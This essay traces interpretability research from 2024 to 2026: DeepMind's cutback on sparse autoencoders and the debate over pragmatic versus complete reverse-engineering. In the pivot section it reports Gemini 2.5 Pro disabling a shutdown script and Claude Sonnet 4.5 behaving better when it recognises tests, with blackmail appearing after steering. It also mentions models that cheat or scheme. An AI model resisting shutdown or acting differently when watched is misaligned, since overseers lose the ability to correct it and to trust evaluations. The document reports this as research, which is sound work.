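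These failures were not fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the study on forgetting. The DeepMind experiment and the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues both used Gemma 2 models and SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a fault in Gemma Scope could have spoiled both. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with a Llama model and another group's SAEs, and no one from the DeepMind team co-wrote the steering study. The combined evidence was therefore stronger than one failed test but weaker than four independent ones.

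### What the team kept

The team cut back SAE research without ending it. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour in models and for finding faults in datasets. They also wanted other researchers to work out why SAEs fail on practical tasks, and thought SAEs that needed less compute might be worth having if their quality was acceptable. But they suspected that the field had put too much effort into the method. They planned to spend more of their time on comparing different versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering.

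The team could imagine returning to sparse autoencoder (SAE) research if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems. They had already seen one hopeful sign in Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design that seemed to reduce some known faults.

The team later released a larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to the 27-billion-parameter version. The collection uses Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*. Yet in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* the team said that fundamental SAE research remained a lower priority. Since the team had never specified how much progress would justify returning to that research, outsiders can't tell whether the Matryoshka design fell short. Anyone who judged the team's priorities by its public releases would also have missed the cut.

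### How the decision fares on the eight questions

Popularity does not explain the move well, because SAEs were the fashionable method in early 2025 and the team was criticising tools it had built and promoted. The team may have gained some standing by being candid, since the forum LessWrong gave the post a prominent place and a moderator praised how well its conclusions matched the evidence, but it could hardly have counted on that. Nobody outside the company knows whether managers also wanted the change.

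The size of the change also fits the evidence. The team responded to several moderately bad results by lowering the priority of sparse autoencoder research, not abandoning it, though it didn't publish how many people moved to other work or for how much of their time.

Doubts about sparse autoencoders began before the DeepMind experiment appeared. Nanda (2024) had already promised, in the December talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, to assess the biggest problems with the method. This is what one would expect if evidence had built up gradually. It also means that the March post doesn't show when the team first considered moving away from the method.

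The weakest answer concerns the stopping condition, because the team published none beforehand. It disclosed its prediction and its criteria for success only when it published the results. The stated prediction is still believable, since it was wrong in a way that reflected badly on the team's own tools. A dated forecast would have let readers check how much weight the team had meant to give this test.

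When the Google DeepMind team chose its new projects, those projects had not yet passed the kind of test that SAEs had failed. The team later applied a similar standard to everything, advising researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and to design new ones only after those had failed. This advice was part of a broader change of direction, which a later section covers.

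### Whether a good SAE could have failed the test

The hardest question is how much more likely the test was to fail if SAEs were a bad bet than if they were a good one. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with clear latents and nothing missing, might not have beaten a dense probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether a classifier copes better with new situations if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He would have preferred a test in which people read the descriptions of the latents and choose which ones a probe may use.

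A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* raised a similar objection. A model might represent "harmful intent" through dozens of simpler concepts, and a probe limited to a few latents would miss most of them, however good the dictionary was. A dense probe can combine any number of weak signals.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform linear probes. They listed several possible causes of the failure, some of which, such as concepts missing from the dictionary, might be fixable with better training. The team's leader replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they can't do it and linear probes can, whatever the reason. The leader also acknowledged that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one result.

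Suppose, for illustration, that a good SAE would lose a contest like this 60% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that SAEs are good should drop to 40% after one loss and to about 23% after three independent losses. But if good SAEs lose these contests for a common reason, such as people repeatedly testing them on the wrong kind of task, three losses are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

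The comparisons that SAEs lost would then have been weak grounds for the decision. SAEs' known faults and the shortage of convincing successes made the case for it much stronger, because Marks's objection doesn't account for them. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of how a model works had good reason to be disappointed. The evidence available in March 2025 justified a partial cut, but not abandoning SAEs.

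### Discovering concepts and detecting them

In *Position* (2025), a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues proposed a common reason for the failures. In every failed task, researchers had named a concept in advance and used the SAE to detect it, add it to a model's output or remove it. Good alternatives to SAEs exist for such tasks. A probe trained on the original activity has more information than one trained on an SAE's version, and prompting is the easiest way to make a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

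SAEs had done better when nobody knew the relevant concept beforehand. Movva and colleagues used one to study which features of a headline attract readers. They trained the SAE on headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement and had a language model describe each one. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful. Anthropic researchers used a close relative of the SAE to examine a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme.

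Peng and colleagues also explain why imperfect latents do less harm in discovery. A researcher who uses an SAE to find the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers can then test it by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE. In detection, the latent's errors carry over into the final result.

This argument conflicts with the DeepMind decision less than it may seem to. Smith and colleagues had listed hypothesis generation among the promising uses of SAEs, and their best result with SAEs was a discovery about their datasets. The remaining dispute is about how much discovery matters compared with detection and steering. SAEs also need to be compared with strong baselines when they are used for discovery. Marks mentioned that in an exercise where teams had to find a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to SAEs.

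### Later evidence about SAEs and probes

Later results don't affect how good the 2025 decision was, but they are relevant to whether anyone should return to SAEs now. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data because there is no list of true concepts to check SAEs against in a real network. The study generated artificial network activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on it. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and many were rare, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

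The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version where every feature was equally common. So the poor results don't apply to all SAEs, although TopK showed no such advantage on a real language model.

That part of the study compared normal SAEs with versions that had an important component fixed at or near its random starting values. If high scores required an SAE to learn the model's real concepts, the restricted versions should have done much worse. They scored 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 on how well a language model's descriptions predicted a latent's behaviour, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in the model's output.

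The match is less complete than these figures suggest, because the probing and editing scores come from different restricted versions. Normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Their results also limit the case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery. If nearly random directions can yield latents with clear descriptions, a clear description is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. This is a serious problem for claims about how a model works, which need a further experiment, such as the intervention researchers used in the rhyming study to confirm that the model was planning ahead. The problem hardly matters for headlines, because researchers can test those hypotheses separately.

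Some newer results support using SAEs for tasks other than discovery. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports using them to tell whether an input resembles a model's training data. It also reports that removing certain directions made a model more resistant to harmful prompts without weakening its general reasoning. Peng and colleagues cite a growing number of successes with concepts chosen in advance, especially where cost matters.

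Linear probes have continued to work well, but the DeepMind score of 0.999 made detecting harmful intent look closer to solved than it was. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a simple probe could detect harmful intent in 12 models with only 100 labelled examples of each kind. It also reported that a high ranking score can hide poor performance in use. One deployed safety classifier scored 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

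In October 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reported that probes trained on one model kept working on later models derived from it. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. In DeepMind's test, the probe had classified such prompts almost perfectly, so success on one set evidently doesn't guarantee success on another. These results don't suggest that SAE probes would have done better.

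## The researchers who followed others into and out of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team ran its own experiment before it cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nobody knows how many of the researchers who took up SAEs before then, or dropped them afterwards, had run any tests themselves. Only a few have explained either decision in public.

### How SAEs became popular

The first people to use SAEs on language models had a good reason to try them, because single neurons were hard to interpret. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, points out that neuroscientists had used similar methods since the 1990s. In 2023 two teams, one of them at Anthropic, reported that many items in an SAE's dictionary had recognisable meanings.

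In May 2024 Anthropic gave a more memorable demonstration. Its researchers found an item for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the chatbot Claude and turned it up. For a short time the public could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge constantly. This showed that the item affected what Claude wrote, but Anthropic hadn't compared turning it up with asking Claude to mention the bridge. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda and Clymer) that people saw the demonstration and decided they needed SAEs to change a model's behaviour, although much easier methods existed.

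Mentoring also spread the technique. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of its popularity to Nanda's charisma and the large number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, included mechanistic interpretability in its summer 2024 cohort, and one participant later co-founded an organisation that builds interpretability tools. When researchers all choose a technique on the same mentor's advice, their choices add little independent evidence for it.

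The most detailed public account by a follower is Daniel Tan's essay *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. Tan says he "committed fully to the nascent SAE bandwagon". He had heard about a way to trace a model's computations through SAE features, and became "incredibly convinced" that such methods would explain language models from end to end. He built a tool for it at a hackathon and then joined Nanda's training programme at MATS. Nanda recalls a more modest view from about that time, that SAEs had a decent chance of being very important and so were worth studying.

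Newcomers could also get results quickly. An SAE's reconstruction error, the difference between the network's activity and the SAE's copy of it, is easy to measure and compare. Early SAEs had a fault called shrinkage, in which the pressure to use few items also made the active ones too weak. According to Sharkey, this and similar faults prompted a rush of papers proposing fixes. But a lower error doesn't necessarily make an SAE more useful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a design called BatchTopK that reconstructed activity better than its predecessor but had mixed results against another design when researchers measured how much the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions of text. Comparisons with methods that used no SAE were rare.

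In August 2024, an interpretability researcher at Stanford wrote that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature", arguing that SAEs had no record of practical successes that justified neglecting other methods. He later recalled meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. He works on a rival method, so he had an interest in criticizing SAEs, but he wrote his objection seven months before DeepMind's announcement.

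### Two departures before DeepMind's

Lee Sharkey was best known for his early work on SAEs, but his group gave them up, mainly for theoretical reasons. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), he said the group had kept noticing conceptual problems with SAEs, and eventually practical ones.

Apollo Research, which Sharkey co-founded before moving to Goodfire, described one of the conceptual problems in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. An SAE looks for patterns in a network's activations, but the network may not use them. For example, an SAE could learn a feature for legal language because legal texts are common in its training data, even if no later part of the network treats them differently.

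Sharkey adds that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the "features" that SAEs are supposed to find. A larger dictionary may split one item into several narrower ones, with no obvious stopping point. A narrow item may also replace a broader one in some cases, so that an item for animals doesn't activate when the text mentions a dog.

His group's alternative, parameter decomposition, breaks up the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine its computations, instead of its activity. It looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Because the components must add up to the original weights, the method can't keep splitting them indefinitely. Filan suggested this was almost an SAE for the weights. Sharkey agreed there were many parallels but was much more satisfied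 with the new approach.

According to Sharkey's list of posts, the first version of this method appeared on 25 January 2025, two months before DeepMind's announcement, so the announcement can't have prompted the move. The two groups were in contact, though, and Sharkey gave an early version of his argument as a talk at DeepMind in 2025. He acknowledged that parameter decomposition solved the problems only "in theory" and did not yet work well on large networks. His group therefore left SAEs for a method with less practical evidence behind it. That was reasonable if the conceptual problems were as serious as he thought, because better engineering wouldn't fix them. Those problems would be a poor reason to switch for someone who only wanted a working detector of harmful requests.

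Tan left even earlier, announcing his decision on 30 December 2024. He and a collaborator had tried to extend the tracing method, but he found the results mediocre. He had also looked for the computations that make a small Gemma model refuse requests, and found little of interest. He admits these findings "weren't very good", and blames poor motivation and a lack of mentorship as well as SAEs. He also had an attractive alternative, because he was about to start working with Owain Evans, whose experiments on the behaviour of language models he admired.

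Tan's departure looks less driven by fashion than his arrival. He joined because of a method he had heard about and left after months of trying to make it work. He found the timing frustrating because optimism about interpretability was growing around him in December 2024, when following the crowd would have meant staying.

Sharkey's theory, Tan's failed projects and DeepMind's tests were therefore different kinds of evidence against relying on SAEs.

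### Hearing that SAEs don't work

Opinion turned against SAEs quickly after March 2025. Sharkey wrote that June that the field seemed to have entered a crisis, and that DeepMind's results had apparently been the last straw. His group was offering a replacement, so he had some reason to see a crisis. But Garriga-Alonso, who still favours SAEs, also calls DeepMind's post the turning point. He reports that people now tell him SAEs don't work, "implying I should work on something else", which he considers an overcorrection.

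Garriga-Alonso had missed the peak of the excitement and says SAEs never helped his own research, which used small networks that he could analyse by hand. He accepts that they have serious faults, such as explaining only about 80% of the variation in a network's activity. But he thinks many of their items are interpretable, and that researchers can work around the missing 20%, for example by adding an "error" term to an analysis, which shows when the SAE has left out something important. In a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, SAEs seemed to produce equally interpretable items from trained and random networks. He thinks the fault probably lies more with the automatic methods for describing the items, which should improve as AI does.

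These are reasons to keep working on SAEs, though they don't show that SAEs will beat simpler methods. He goes too far in calling the search for such concepts "the only way" to understand language models fully, since Sharkey's group is trying another way. But he is right that the results didn't support a claim as strong as "SAEs don't work".

The news also changed as people passed it on. Garriga-Alonso writes that DeepMind's team was stopping work on SAEs, but it had only cut back. Nanda may have added to the confusion. When Josh Clymer of Redwood Research asked him in public whether his team had given up on SAEs, he answered "Basically", and the audience laughed. He then explained that the team still used them as one tool among several and didn't think the whole field should abandon them.

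Suppose two doctoral students, Ines and Leo, both drop SAEs in April 2025. Ines has read DeepMind's results and the earlier tests on 113 datasets, and thinks they undermine her project. Leo has only heard that DeepMind's team has moved on. Ines has responded to evidence about SAEs and Leo to a social signal, but Leo's decision may still be reasonable, because the team's move may reflect information that isn't in the published tests. Nanda, for example, said he had a decent idea of the unfinished work in the field and doubted that any of it would change his mind.

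Leo does need to know what the team did. Say he is 50% confident that SAEs are a good bet. He thinks a team like DeepMind's would cut back 60% of the time if SAEs were a bad bet and 30% of the time if they were a good one, so hearing that the team has cut back should lower his confidence to 33%. He thinks the team would stop completely 30% of the time if SAEs were a bad bet and 5% of the time if they were a good one, so if he hears, wrongly, that it has stopped completely, his confidence will fall to 14%. His reasoning would be correct, but the report would be false, which he could have learned from the first page of DeepMind's post.

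Leo would also learn less from the decision if his goal differed from the team's, for instance if he only wanted to know how language models represent grammar.

### Whether researchers really left

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes one SAE study from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, although its collection ended on 12 October. If most researchers had abandoned SAEs in 2025, papers about them should have become scarcer by 2026.

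| Main topic of the study | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing SAEs | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Interpreting and testing their items | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Tracing computations and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Language, knowledge and text analysis | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve. The figures cover only the studies that the survey selected, and a 2024 preprint counts as 2025 if a conference published it that year. Some of the later papers therefore report work that began before DeepMind's announcement. Still, the table does not support the idea that people generally stopped working on SAEs, since even the number of safety and alignment studies increased.

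Most of the increase between 2025 and 2026 came from work on speech, images and other media. Without that work, the total rose only from 52 to 55. The number of papers on designing SAEs, which DeepMind's team had cut back on, fell slightly. This is consistent with some of the original enthusiasts leaving SAEs while researchers in neighbouring fields took them up, but the survey didn't follow individuals, so it can't show who left or arrived. Work on SAEs was continuing in November 2026, when *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined several public collections of SAEs and some that its researchers had trained.

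SAEs may have lost prestige among alignment researchers without losing many users. Garriga-Alonso's evidence is what people told him, and people can call a technique finished while others still publish on it.

### The charge of hero worship

Dan Hendrycks said mechanistic interpretability as a whole had been dominant for years, although its disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He was responding in an online comment to Nanda, who had described his team's wider change of direction in December 2025. Hendrycks thanked him and added, "Most people pivot quietly." He then urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah, whom he described as a close friend of the community's inner circle.

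Hendrycks left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021, so his scepticism isn't only hindsight. That doesn't show that the evidence available then should have convinced everyone else. In his essay with Hiscott, he recommends representation engineering, a competing approach that he helped to develop and that studies patterns across many neurons.

The comment met more disagreement than he expected. One person replied that hero worship was a fault of society as a whole and could be good for motivation, but that people would do better to admire qualities of character than particular individuals and their ideas. This person thought that deliberately looking for neglected problems helped counter hero worship. Another defended paying special attention to exceptional people, arguing that a few people have far more impact than the rest, but agreed that the community overvalued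 theory and curiosity compared with trying simple methods first.

Neither reply disputed that admiration for Olah had helped make the approach popular. Even if a few researchers are exceptional, their followers still need to check whether a particular idea works. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an agenda's track record should determine how much attention it gets. That is a good rule for an old agenda but gives little guidance on a new one. In 2023 SAEs had hardly any track record, and the reputation of the people proposing them was one of the few things a newcomer could judge them by.

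The Stanford researcher offers better evidence that status affected people's judgments. He says that most negative evaluations of SAEs, including one he co-wrote, had little effect until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then changed abruptly. We would expect this if people cared more about who was speaking than about the results. But critics with no stake in a rival method are more credible, and DeepMind's team was criticising tools it had built. Its post also combined results from several groups, so people may have been responding to the accumulated evidence.

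Tan, Sharkey and Nanda published their reasons, but nobody appears to have surveyed the people who dropped SAEs without publishing theirs. We therefore don't know how many left because of a test, a theory, a grant or a casual conversation.

### Shannon's bandwagon

People can also rush to follow a sound idea. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published what became known as information theory. It treats information as a quantity measured in bits, regardless of what a message means. Liversidge (1987) describes how professors in the social sciences and other fields that lacked mathematical models rushed to adapt the theory, encouraged by its misleading name. The engineer John Pierce, in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), judged that most papers on the subject up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work, and that many of the first people to discuss it hadn't really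 understood it.

Shannon himself objected to the rush, warning in "The Bandwagon", a short 1956 article, that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*). He added that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences.

If a psychologist took up information theory because it was fashionable and dropped it when the fashion passed, that would have given engineers no reason to doubt it as a tool. In 1973, Pierce still considered Shannon's original theorems of primary importance.

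Garriga-Alonso could say the same about people who took up and then dropped SAEs because others did. But engineers could check Shannon's proofs without caring who else believed them. SAEs have no comparable proof, so their value depends on what people can do with them. In 2025, researchers had to judge that from a few mixed results and one another's opinions.

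## The dispute over giving up full reverse-engineering

Many researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help them reverse-engineer neural networks completely, so that people could explain everything a model computes. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had given up that goal. The team now chose problems for their relevance to the safety of future AI systems and measured its progress with proxy tasks, and it called on others to join it. Within three weeks three other researchers had published replies, and none fully agreed.

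Nanda's view had been changing for some time and, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, had gone from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". This doesn't necessarily mean he expected less value from the work. A 5% chance of something worth 1,000 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of something worth 100, so the team needed further reasons to change direction.

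### Why the team moved

It gave reasons of all three kinds that can justify leaving an agenda whatever its popularity: disappointing results, changed circumstances and a better route.

The disappointing results went beyond SAEs. For example, if a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled one did. The team came to think that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers had been finding the clear structure but had made little progress in understanding the rest. This is evidence that complete reverse-engineering is slow and difficult, but not that it is impossible. The team said it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment.

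Circumstances had changed because AI models had become more capable. Before 2025, they had barely shown any sign of recognising when they were being tested. Now some often did, and some cheated on tasks or showed hints of scheming, so researchers could study these behaviours instead of speculating about them. These models were also harder to reverse-engineer because they reasoned at length, used tools and took many steps to finish a task.

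The team thought its strongest argument was that the new approach already seemed to work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The team did not have to look inside the network to find this out. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted despite the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

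### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 0% score

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. But Sonnet was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its internal activity. Nanda described the method in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement. The researchers took the model's activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted its activity on one about talking to a real user. This gave them a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that roughly represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from Sonnet's activity,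 the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind's team considered this a good proxy task because the real goal is to stop far more capable models from behaving differently when tested, and Sonnet was one of the best available stand-ins for them. The work also showed that partial understanding could be enough. One pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAEs, though the team would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

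The 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use. The vector might have contained ideas connected with misbehaviour, and so caused the misbehaviour it appeared to reveal. The team doubted this but thought it important to check. It also reported that several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have removed the talk of tests but not its suspicion that it was being tested, or the vectors that did lead to blackmail may have had some other effect.

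*Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, published by the same Google DeepMind team in June 2026, complicates the example further. Across three sets of artificial scenarios, Gemini acted unethically less often when its reasoning treated the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it treated it as a puzzle or a role-play. The team had no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour. If they did, removing a model's awareness that a scenario is artificial could make the model look either better or worse, depending on what it thinks the scenario is for. Steering may still be worth trying on a model that passes every test, because any misbehaviour it uncovers deserves attention. If a model already fails, good behaviour after steering is only weak evidence that it is safe.

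In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Amer (2026) supports the pragmatic approach but asks how anyone would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The team had warned of this danger. For instance, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss strategic deception. The team advised researchers to keep looking for such flaws, but Amer objects that it didn't say who should look, when or how. The Gemini finding is encouraging because the team was willing to complicate its favourite case, but it doesn't provide the missing procedure.

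### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the announcement. Gao compared complete understanding of a network to a debugger, a tool that shows programmers what a program is doing. Programmers who lack one often print out a few values at a time and form a misleading picture, when a debugger may have shown them several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding a network might similarly settle questions that observing its behaviour can't, such as whether a model that behaves well is scheming.

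Gao also expected future AI to look very different from today's models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail. This is a fair criticism of the Sonnet work, because researchers who don't know exactly what a steering vector changed can't be confident that a similar one will work on the next model.

Gao agreed with DeepMind's team on the need for feedback but proposed a different source of it. If researchers think a small part of a network produces some behaviour, they can neutralise everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers start with easier tests and try to work up to stricter ones. Gao admitted that few people want to write a paper about passing a stricter test, because the result may look no more impressive than an older one that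 passed an easier test. Gao proposed that the field give more credit for rigour.

Researchers had made progress. In 2022 they explained one simple language behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the explanation left out another major type of component. By late 2025 Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how the team trained models with most of the connections set to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do each task. On average these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

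But these were new models that the team had built to be easy to interpret. The paper also describes "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's activity and an ordinary model's, which might eventually help to explain parts of existing systems. Gao hoped the work could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but accepted that the method itself could not scale to the most capable models. DeepMind's team had also acknowledged progress on interpretable models but seen no sign that they would become efficient enough to scale that far. The two sides therefore agreed about the main limitation, but Gao thought small models could teach researchers how to understand larger ones, while DeepMind's team thought most additional researchers would achieve more on other work.

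One commenter told Gao that complete understanding was unattainable because a model learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter added that if the aim was only to give better answers than simpler methods do, it was unclear how that differed from the pragmatic aim. Another commenter thought pragmatic tools would reach a limit, since using them gives models an incentive to hide what the tools detect. On this view, an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

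### Letting an AI do the understanding

Jacob Steinhardt, whom DeepMind's team had credited with influencing its views, took a middle position in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Steinhardt thought that the pragmatic approach paid too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach was indirect and possibly hopeless. Steinhardt instead proposed training AI assistants to interpret other models. In one such system, an encoder reduces a model's internal activity to a short list of concepts, and a decoder that sees only that list predicts what the model will do or answers people's questions about it. Researchers can measure how accurate the decoder's predictions are and try to improve the system with more data and computing power.

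This combines a measurable task with the hope of complete understanding, but the assistant would have the understanding, and people would learn only what it could convey. That might satisfy someone who wants a reliable detector of deception. Gao would presumably still want to check that the assistant's explanations were faithful.

### Whether judging by tasks selects against understanding

DeepMind's team wanted to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), Yogesh argues that this rule will gradually eliminate research that produces understanding. Working with a network's internals takes extra effort, yet the results must compete with methods that ignore them. Suppose one method catches 90% of deceptive answers and shows how the model produces them, while another catches 92% but doesn't explain them. A field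 that judges methods only by score will drop the first, even if what it revealed would have helped with the next generation of models.

The team's partial answer was that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when one group gives a model a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. For a project that aims to explain something, the task may be as simple as predicting the result of an experiment, and beating a rival method matters less. Yogesh's criticism is therefore strongest for projects that develop methods, which the team expected to provide most of interpretability's contribution to safety.

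The team worried about the opposite bias. It thought interpretability researchers, including its own members, were too fond of elaborate, intellectually satisfying techniques. Both biases are plausible, and which one does more harm depends partly on what the research is for.

### The same evidence and different choices

The team listed the beliefs its argument depended on. One was that the main priority is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Another was that research should pay off within about ten years. The team was uncertain when AGI would arrive but took seriously the possibility that it was two to five years away. It added that frequent feedback would be valuable even if AGI were 20 years away.

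An invented example shows how much the time horizon matters. Suppose everyone agrees that complete reverse-engineering has a 10% chance of success within ten years and a 40% chance within thirty. Success is worth 100, but only if it comes before dangerous AI, and pragmatic work is worth 20 in either case. Someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years would value reverse-engineering at 10 and prefer pragmatic work, while someone who expects it in thirty would value reverse-engineering at 40 and prefer that. A person unsure between the two dates would do better with reverse-engineering if they think the later one is more than one-third likely.

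Different goals can also reverse the choice. If the first person also values partial knowledge of how networks work at 15, reverse-engineering rises from 10 to 25 and becomes the better option. None of these people has misread the evidence, and new results could still change their minds. If work on sparse circuits raised the chance of success within ten years from 10% to 25%, even someone with a short horizon and no interest in knowledge for its own sake should go back to reverse-engineering.

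*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a reply first given as a workshop talk, shows how different researchers' goals can be. Bau, who leads a research group that studies how AI models represent facts and meaning, wanted researchers to use these models to ask what thinking is, even without a practical reason. Bau's example was Galileo, who turned a telescope from ships to the sky. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious and had long been working on the great scientific questions of the time, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, which lets researchers follow their curiosity if they start somewhere promising and later test what they find. Even so, someone who wants to know what thinking is has little reason to drop a finding because it doesn't help with a safety task.

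In the comments on the announcement, the researcher Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about what progress looks like, which no interpretability result would have settled. Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Shah replied that nearly all progress is incremental and that many people think incremental work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. He first took Ngo to mean that everyone would die unless someone understood intelligence from first principles. Ngo denied this and put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, but he thought that engineering fixes relied on luck and that only principled work was dependably good.

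### Reading moves made after the call

The team's advice was about where additional researchers should go, so it matters how many people each approach already had. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200, which is about two to seven times as many. These figures are rough, because *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is based on about two hours' work per entry by people who weren't specialists in most of the topics, and it lists Lee Sharkey under both approaches. DeepMind's team also found it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

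By mid-2026 the team had moved far from its old agenda. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of its posts, begins with SAE research in 2024 and ends with five posts from June 2026, mostly about how models behave and how training shapes them. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team took Gemini models that had only learned to predict text and trained them on example answers. The models then scored much like the finished products on safety tests, which suggests that later stages of training had changed little. The team hadn't expected this and planned to intervene at the example-answer stage in future. The result is useful, but nobody knows what the team would have found had it continued with reverse-engineering.

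Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the interpretability team also worked on probes and helped deploy Google's defences against misuse. They believe the team's change of strategy "significantly influenced" interpretability research outside the company. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible, since their wider safety group advised on more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years.

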